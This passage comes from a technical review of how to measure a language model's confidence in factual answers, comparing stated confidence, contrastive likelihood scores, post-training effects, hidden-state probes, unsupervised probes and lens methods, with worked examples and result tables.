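Stated confidence has problems that changing the context for the token probability would not solve. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers and had models state a probability, the confidence in a correct answer depended on its spelling. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the benchmark's standard form of a name than for another accepted form, but only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. In 46% of the pairs of correct and wrong answers, both received the same confidence. On questions a model had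 got wrong, it stated about as much confidence in its own wrong answer as in the correct one.

Kissling and colleagues inserted "possibly", "certainly" or a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that" into their test sentences and measured closed-set confidence as before. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence fairly consistently, while the percentages had erratic effects. "Certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the instruction-tuned gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, which is hard to explain given the word's meaning. The insertions also lowered accuracy, by up to 15 percentage points for gemma-7b. The models may have seen fewer sentences of that form in training.

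### Comparing a claim's likelihood under "true" and "false"

P(True) gives the model a claim and asks for a verdict. Srey and colleagues turn this round. They tell the model that a true statement follows and compute the log-likelihood of the claim. Then they tell it that a false statement follows and compute the log-likelihood again. For a claim y with L tokens, the score is

E(y) = [log P(y | "The following statement is factually true:") − log P(y | "The following statement is factually false:")] / L

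Srey and colleagues average this over five pairs of introductions with different wording. They convert the result to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), after adding a term for the collection's base rate π:

C_contrast = σ( E(y) + log(π / (1 − π)) )

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a claim is true equal its prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the claim's probability among true statements divided by its probability among false ones. Nobody knows those two probabilities, so the formula uses the language model's estimates. Dividing by L departs from Bayes' rule, so the result is only an approximation.

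The subtraction is meant to cancel distortions. A rare place name lowers the claim's log-likelihood under both introductions by a similar amount, and so does an awkward phrase. Srey and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error for the version without division by L. Suppose the model's errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, and the base rate is correct. Then

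calibration error ≤ (s / (2√2)) · √(1 − ρ)

The closer the correlation is to 1, the smaller the error can be. A high correlation between the errors is plausible because the same model scores the same words twice, but the proof doesn't establish it.

Suppose an eight-token claim has a log-likelihood of −30 after the "true" introduction and −34 after the "false" one. Then E(y) is 4 / 8 = 0.5. If true and false claims are equally common, the base-rate term is zero and the confidence is σ(0.5) = 0.62. Without the division by eight, it would be σ(4) = 0.98. Length normalisation therefore moves the scores towards 0.5, which lowers the ECE on a balanced test set even if the scores contain little information.

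The base rate can easily outweigh the evidence. If the same claim came from the new GPTKB, which has a base rate of 0.945, the base-rate term would be 2.84 and the confidence would be 0.97. When Srey and colleagues assumed equal shares of true and false claims but varied the real share of false claims between 10% and 90%, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. With the correct base rate, it fell as low as 0.04.

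The main test covers 48,680 short statements on six topics, with 12 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The contrastive score had the lowest average ECE, 0.115, compared with 0.129 for the maximum sequence probability baseline. Srey and colleagues point out that this baseline did better in six of the eight languages. The contrastive score had the better average because its ECE was very low in Hindi and Thai, where it hardly separated true statements from false ones and its Brier scores were close to the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get.

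The contrastive score does better on ranking, with an AUROC of 0.778 in English, compared with 0.744 for normalised P(True) and 0.552 for maximum sequence probability. Averaged over all languages, the contrastive score and normalised P(True) were nearly equal, at 0.689 and 0.694. Using only the log-likelihood after the "true" introduction gave 0.631, so the subtraction does remove some interference. The contrastive score needs no list of rival answers and no yes-or-no reply, so it is a reasonable option for individual triples if one can write them as sentences and roughly knows the base rate.

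### What post-training does to output scores

Most models in use have gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that people prefer or that pass some check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the usual finding that these steps harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

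A simple case shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose that for some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and let q be the probability the model gives to the more common answer. Training to predict text minimises

−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. A reward of 1 for every right answer has the average

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

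which is highest at q = 1. A model that always gives the more common answer earns the most reward, but its output probability no longer shows that the answer is wrong 40% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* adds a related point from work by Kalai and colleagues in 2025. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always pays.

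Nakkiran and colleagues develop this argument for base models. If a model's answers had a total probability of 70% on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of every wording of those answers. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument works only if the model can predict, before its first word, which answer it is about to give. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements are possible, but they partly assume that training removes them.

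Their experimental results matched the theory. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did asking a base model to reason step by step first, which makes the final answer hard to predict at the outset.

Supervised fine-tuning can reverse the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trains it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, some generated by the model itself, lowered the ECE to 0.034. More reinforcement learning left it at 0.135, slightly better than before, but only because the model got more answers right. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, gave a similar result to reinforcement learning.

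Reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm calibration, since much depends on what it rewards. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that computes the reward from the model's own token-level confidence. The method improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

Post-training can also make answers depend more on phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and finds the chat version more sensitive to the wording of a question. Combining several paraphrases hardly improved the base version's calibration, because its scores were already well calibrated for each wording. If newer models behave the same way, relying on a score from a single prompt is riskier with a chat model than with a base model.

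Srey and colleagues tested a contrastive score on base models with plain text and on instruction-tuned models with the usual chat formatting. Its ECE was better in the second setting (0.088, against 0.140), but its AUROC was worse (0.652, against 0.736). The better ECE complicates the view that post-training simply ruins calibration. Normalised P(True) got worse on both measures, and its AUROC dropped from 0.782 to 0.550, barely better than chance. For anyone who wants to filter recovered facts, worse ranking is a more serious problem than worse calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple rescaling repaired much of the miscalibration in their own post-trained models, but a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can't improve the AUROC.

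## Confidence read from the model's hidden states

Training a probe requires questions with known answers. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's behaviour, uses a typical method. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer and label them 1 and 0. They run the question with each answer through the model and record every layer's hidden state at the last token. They fit a logistic regression to each layer's hidden states as a probe, and keep the layer whose probe best ranks a separate set of answers. They use that probe to score all new answers.

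### From hidden state to probability

A logistic regression turns a hidden state h into a score:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. For example, an invented hidden state might have only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights of (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and b = 0.4. Then w · h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the sigmoid of 1.1 is 0.75.

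Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the following loss is as low as possible on average, where y is the label:

−[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

Suppose 100 answers in the training data have hidden states so similar that the probe gives them all the same score, p, and 75 of the answers are correct. The average loss is −0.75 · log p − 0.25 · log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.75. A probe score therefore estimates how often the label is 1 among training examples with similar hidden states. The model itself does not store 0.75 anywhere as its probability for the answer, and the same hidden state would get a different score if the probe were trained on different labels.

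The share of correct answers in the training data also affects the scores. In the *LUMOS* recipe, exactly half of the training answers are correct, so the scores reflect a base rate of 0.5. On a collection where 94.5% of facts are correct, they would be too low on average unless adjusted for the higher base rate.

Some probes don't produce probabilities at all. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states of the correct cases (μ₁) and of the incorrect cases (μ₀), and measure how far a new hidden state lies in the direction from one average to the other:

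score(h) = (h − μ) · d / ‖d‖, with d = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ = (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2

The result can be any number, such as 3.2 or −1.7. We can use it to rank facts, but calibration applies only once we convert it to a probability.

More complicated probes have not helped much. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks, using 600 training examples per subject area. The networks were much worse calibrated, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear and two-layer probes performed equally well. Some methods combine probe scores with output scores. *You Only Think Once* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, feeds the hidden state and seven features of the output into a logistic regression. These features include the average and lowest log-probability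 of the answer's tokens.

### Labels and wrong answers

The meaning of a probe's score depends on how its training examples were labeled. Some researchers label statements as true or false regardless of who wrote them, and their probe estimates whether a statement of that kind is true. Others label the model's own answers as right or wrong, so their probe estimates how often the model is right when it has similar hidden states. Still others label questions by whether the model can answer them.

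Grading a single reply gives a noisy label for a question. If a model correctly answers "Everett" in 30 of 50 attempts and names a wrong town in the rest, a label based on one attempt could be 1 or 0. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also trains probes on the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, which would be 0.6 here. A probe trained on these shares estimates how often the model answers a question correctly.

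Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as incorrect. With the second approach, a low probe score may mean that the model is about to decline to answer rather than state a falsehood.

The source of the wrong answers is just as important. If the training set pairs American engineers with random birthplaces such as Osaka, a probe can do well by detecting implausible answers. It may then give a high score to a plausible wrong answer, such as "Boston" for Vannevar Bush. *LUMOS* reduces this risk by taking wrong answers from the model's own replies where it can, and picks from the remaining answer choices only when the model has made no mistake. In a related result, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size, when judging answers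 with P(True), were better at separating correct from incorrect answers if the answers came from smaller models.

*LUMOS* reports its results as the average score the probe gives to correct answers. This average can mislead, because it would also rise if the probe gave higher scores to every answer, right or wrong.

### Probes that see only the question

A probe that reads the question "Where was Vannevar Bush born?" before the model answers gives one score for the question, so the triples with Everett and Boston would get the same score. That score can help decide which questions to trust the model on, but it can't choose between two answers. The probe can only do that if it also reads the answer, as in Gekhman and colleagues' search for hidden knowledge.

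Kadavath and colleagues trained an early score of this type, called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the score to predict the share that were correct. They retrained the whole language model along with the added classifier, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, which would leave the model unchanged. In their 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and was very well calibrated.

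It did less well on LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage of a story. The AUROC was 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 0.5 would get. The confidence scores were low for nearly all passages. Training on four kinds of task, including this one, improved the AUROC to 0.853 and the Brier score to 0.108.

P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The scores do depend on the particular model, but a gap of about 0.06 is small when one model knows the answer and the other doesn't.

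A high P(IK) doesn't require a stored fact either. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article that gave the answer. Another example, which the researchers credit to Owain Evans, involves no particular fact. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random.

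Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, leaving the models unchanged. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of each question. They trained the probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question text alone, using embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

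| Model and score | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, probe | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question text | 0.759 | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.598 |
| Mistral 7B, probe | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B, question text | 0.846 | 0.673 | 0.710 | 0.638 | 0.559 |
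| Mistral 7B, stated confidence | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.525 |

On trivia, the classifier given only the question's text beat the probe for five of the six models. So when a probe does well on questions like its training data, that is weak evidence that it has detected something in the model that one couldn't guess from the question. The results on other factual subjects are better evidence, because the probe usually beat the text classifier there. However, the paper overstates the probe's improvement over the best alternative on birth years, giving it as 10 to 22 points in the text when its own table shows 6 to 12.

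No score worked well on the maths word problems. This may be a problem with applying a probe trained on trivia to maths, since the question-only probes that *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained directly on maths and coding tasks clearly outperformed surface features such as question length. That study also found that hidden states encode how hard a question is for the model, which differs from how hard it is for people.

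Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the trivia probe scored those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein highest. The wrong answers with the highest scores included 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. "I don't know" replies scored lowest, below wrong attempts, even though both had the same training label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the score as a form of confidence, but these examples would also fit a probe that mainly detects how well known a person is. Such a probe could easily give a high score to a false triple about a famous person.

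### Which token and which layer

When a model replies in full sentences, the last token may be far from the fact. A model asked for Connecticut's capital might reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue from there. Orgad and colleagues therefore read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens (here, "Hartford"), which are the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed. They use a second language model to find these tokens in each reply.

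The researchers tested four models on ten datasets. The next table shows the AUROC for two of those models on trivia and maths. One row uses an output score, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens.

| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
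| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Probes work best at the exact answer in all four columns, but the gain varies. For Llama 3 on trivia, moving the probe there from the last token adds only 0.02. Choosing better tokens also improves output scores in many cases, so comparing a probe at the exact answer with an output score averaged over the whole reply would overstate the probe's advantage.

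Orgad and colleagues also trained probes at every layer and at many points in the reply. Probes did well right after the question, less well as the reply went on, and best at the exact answer. The researchers take the early peak as a sign of the model's general ability to answer the question, which question-only probes are meant to measure. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reads the hidden state of reasoning models between these two points, just before the answer, and finds that a linear probe there is far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of factual questions.

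The best layers are usually in the middle or later part of the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers ranked questions poorly and that performance levelled off about halfway through the model. In preliminary tests for *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, averaging hidden states across layers worked better than using any single layer.

A model with 32 layers and five candidate tokens allows 160 probes, and the one that scores best on a small test set will look better than it is. Researchers therefore need to choose the layer and token on one set of questions and report results on another. If they choose by AUROC, as *LUMOS* does, the probe may still be poorly calibrated.

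### Moving a probe to other questions

If models had one general way of marking a statement as true, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of their ten datasets and applying it to the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, which at first sight supports the idea.

Two details weaken that support. The researchers used the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which counts a reversed ranking as a success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on new data would therefore get 0.7, but someone without labels for that data wouldn't know to reverse its scores. The probes also rarely beat the lowest logit in the exact answer, a measure that requires no training, so most of the apparent transfer could come from information already available in the output.

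Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another, or from one test of common-sense reasoning to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several separate ways. The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fits this pattern, since it worked for cities and birth years but not for maths word problems. When they trained a separate probe on each of the smaller datasets, the probes' directions were mostly at right angles to each other. They suspect that some of these probes had learned quirks of a dataset that happen to correlate with correct answers.

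A probe can lose its calibration on a new kind of question and still rank answers usefully. On a maths test, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched the share of correct answers. For recovered facts, a probe trained on birthplaces might rank triples about record labels sensibly, while a score of 0.9 corresponds to a quite different share of correct triples than it did for birthplaces.

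Probes also detect some kinds of error better than others. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 replies to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single reply. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* likewise lists consistent wrong answers among the errors its probe does not detect.

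In a last experiment, Orgad and colleagues let the probe choose one of the 30 replies. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions. The large gains came where the model seldom preferred the right answer. In some of these groups, one wrong answer makes up at least half the replies to each question, so a majority vote is bound to fail. Over a whole set of questions, the probe's advantage can be small, and in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* the probe did about as well as a majority vote.

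### Equal ranking, different calibration

A probe can improve calibration without ranking answers any better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. A typical question is which court will hold a hearing, and most prompts include news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and states the probability that it is right.

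The researchers compared this stated confidence with a probe on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The probe reads layer 21 of 36, late in the reasoning. It uses a summary of how hidden-state values vary together across tokens, rather than a single token's hidden state. The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, assuming the paper lists these figures in the same order as its calibration errors. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. When stated confidence was above 0.5, it was too high. For example, forecasts with a stated probability of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

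The probe had an advantage unrelated to hidden states, because it was trained on thousands of labelled forecasts to match how often the model is right. The stated probabilities were not adjusted in this way. Since the two scores rank forecasts almost equally well, adjusting the stated probabilities similarly might remove much of the difference in calibration. An experiment with maths problems in the same paper gives some support for this. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the adjusted stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe 0.143, although the probe ranked answers better.

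Sarfati and colleagues also seem to have chosen the forecasting probe partly by its test results, which could make it look somewhat better than it is. They tried three ways of combining tokens at 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning, and justify their choice with results on the same 3,020 forecasts. For two other models, they made the choice on separate data, and the probes were again better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air.

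These results concern forecasts rather than stored facts. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the articles mention the answer. It couldn't do that when someone asks for Vannevar Bush's birthplace without giving any text. Probes that read only the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so the ranking seems to depend mostly on the question and its articles, and hardly at all on the answer the model then gives.

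### Probes trained without truth labels

All these probes depend on somebody knowing which answers are correct. Burns and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2022, based on the fact that a claim and its denial can't both be true. One writes each claim twice, once marked as true and once marked as false, and records the hidden state for both versions. The probe gives them scores p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

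(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalizes the trivial solution of scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe could also reach a loss of zero by detecting the word "true" at the end of each first version. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average hidden state of all the "true" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "false" versions. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so deciding which end of the scale means "true" requires outside information.

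A probe can also be consistent without detecting whether claims are true. For example, a probe that detects whether most people would agree with a claim can give opposite scores to the claim and its denial. It would have a low loss but would be wrong about every popular misconception.

The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities. The loss is lowest when one score is 1 and the other is 0, so training pushes them towards the extremes regardless of how often the probe is right. The formula doesn't ensure that 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true, and checking whether they are requires labels, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

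### Reading intermediate layers through the output matrix

Hidden states can also yield a score without any classifier for truth. At the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, the output matrix W, to get a logit for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · h_ℓ)

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes each layer as making a small change to a prediction of the next token, so one can stop at an earlier layer and see the prediction so far. For example, after "Vannevar Bush was born in", one could measure the probability of "Everett" at layer 20, or find the first layer at which "Everett" is the most likely next token.

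The early readings are often nonsense because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the hidden states of the first layers don't yet have the form that the output matrix requires. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. In the birthplace example, that would be "in". A low probability for "Everett" at such a layer may reflect a bad reading rather than a fact the model doesn't know.

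The tuned lens is meant to fix this by translating each layer's hidden state before computing the probabilities. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector, both learned separately for each layer. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final output, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Facts often show up in much earlier layers with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

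A tuned lens learns to predict what the model will output, unlike a correctness probe, which learns from labels that come from outside the model. This limits what a tuned-lens score can add. If the final layer gives "Boston" a probability of 0.9, training pushes the lens towards "Boston" at every layer, even if an earlier hidden state contains evidence for "Everett".

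## Why probe and output scores disagree

A probe and an output score can differ on which answers are likely to be correct, even when the model, questions and answers are the same. One possible reason is that the hidden states contain knowledge that never reaches the output. Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for this in questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and called it hidden knowledge. Later work on other tasks found that most of the information does reach the output, but a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no" can hide it.

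### Ranking the answers to a single question

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact relative to a score. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose "Everett" and "Everett, Massachusetts" are both acceptable answers and three other towns are wrong. Pairing each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives six pairs, and a score that orders five of them correctly has K = 0.83. A second measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Unlike AUROC over a whole collection, K compares only answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording each to save computation.

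Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score from its hidden states has a clearly higher average K than any output score. Nobody can try every output score, so they tried three: the sequence probability, its length-normalised version and P(True). They left out stated confidence, which had done badly in early trials. Their result therefore covers only knowledge that these three scores miss, and a better output score might reveal some of it.

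The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of about 1,700 questions, the candidates were the 1,000 sampled answers and the model's default answer, which it gives by always picking the most probable next token. For 64% of questions, the candidates did not include the reference answer from Wikidata, so the researchers added it by hand. A larger model from a different family labelled each candidate as correct or incorrect. The researchers trained a linear probe on one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 2,000 other questions about the same four relations. For this training, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions the model already answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to tell correct from incorrect answers and not merely recognise questions the model can answer.

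The probe had the highest average K for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score, as in an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and it did so well on Llama that the probe could improve on it only slightly.

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

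The practical gains were smaller. Selecting the highest-scoring sampled answer gave an accuracy of 23.7% with the probe and 22.3% with the sequence probability, compared with 21.2% for the default answer. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe raised its accuracy by only one percentage point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. A score can rank many more pairs correctly without changing which answer comes first. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest output score. Accuracy with the probe rose to 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates, so much of the potential gain depends on answers that the models almost never generate.

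### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
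| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three of the incorrect answers and level with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. It scores "Volvo" above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", so it ranks five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so this question counts as perfect knowledge.

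Yet the probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.080. Anyone who read this as a probability would conclude that the answer is almost certainly wrong. Keeping only facts with scores above 0.5 would discard all six candidates, including the two correct ones. K is still perfect because 0.080 is higher than 0.065. With such a narrow margin, a wrong answer to another question could easily score higher than "Volvo", and this would not lower K.

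Gekhman and colleagues don't explain why the scores are so low, but the training data may be part of the reason. The probe was trained on questions that Gemma answers correctly by default, whereas Gemma's default answer to this question, "BMW", is wrong. Adjusting for the base rate would push 0.080 even lower, because half of the answers in the training data were correct, while wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 among the sampled candidates.

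### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that much of what looks like hidden knowledge may already be visible in the output. They gave language models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

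Its logits contained much more information than its answers. Villuri and colleagues computed the margin between the two possible replies:

m = z_YES − z_NO

If the model must answer YES or NO, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.1 and 3.6, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.4 and 1.9. The model answers YES to all four and gets half of them right. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, so raising the threshold from 0 to 3 would make every answer correct.

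The real margins overlapped more than those in this example, but they had the same problem. All 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a linear probe. Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new threshold, about 2.93, and tested it on logical structures they had not used for fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They also got 81% by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires no labels but does require knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

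Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They brought the average margin down to about zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but changed the order of the margins much less. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the margins moved further from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93).

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks in larger models:

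| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free replies because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of logic or thresholds.

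An advantage of 0.008 is very small, but the task had become so easy at 8B that there was little room to improve on the margin. The margin put about 2% of pairs in the wrong order, and the probe made around 40% fewer errors. Villuri and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about the ant's final position. On short paths, which the 0.6B model could partly follow, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, an advantage of 0.118. On longer paths, neither did much better than chance. So the probe may help most when a model has partly worked out the answer. This could also apply to obscure facts like the ones Gekhman and colleagues used, where the models' default answers were right only about a fifth of the time.

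The threshold problem in these models seems to depend more on size and prompt format than on post-training, even though post-training rewards agreeable replies. The base version of the 0.6B model already had margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the base 4B model's margins had almost no offset.

### What the threshold does not explain

The finding about thresholds is a strong objection to any study that compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers. Gekhman and colleagues made a different comparison, between one ranking and another. They computed P(True) from the logits of just two options, the letters A for "correct" and B for "incorrect":

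P(True) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

P(True) is the sigmoid σ of the margin z_A − z_B. Because σ is an increasing function, P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the margin, so the study already included the kind of score that Villuri and colleagues recommend.

Moving the threshold by τ changes the score to σ(z_A − z_B − τ). This subtracts τ from z_A − z_B for every answer to the question, so the answers' order and K stay the same. For the Volvo question, a shift large enough to bring P(True) for "BMW" down to 0.5 would still leave it above "Volvo". Even a separate threshold for each question wouldn't change K. The 40% gap in K therefore can't come from a constant offset. The only exception is that rounding may make probabilities very close to 1 equal, which would lower K a little because ties count as failures.

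An offset that differs between answers to the same question could lower K. For example, a model might tend to accept any famous company, which would raise the score of "BMW" more than that of "Volvo Buses". The choice of answer labels can also matter. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4B model answer with arbitrary letters, using B for "follows" and A for "does not follow", the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 in one order of the options. The ranking was almost completely reversed, which no threshold could fix. Gekhman and colleagues also used letters, but they assigned A to "correct", which is more natural. P(True) beat the other output scores, so it can't have been reversed in the same way, but it might have done better with words as labels.

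The two studies also test different abilities. The prompts in the logic and grid tasks contain everything needed for the answer, while a question about a bus manufacturer requires the model to rely on what it learned in training. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic, so their results don't establish how much of a stored fact reaches the output.

### What the probe learns from its training data

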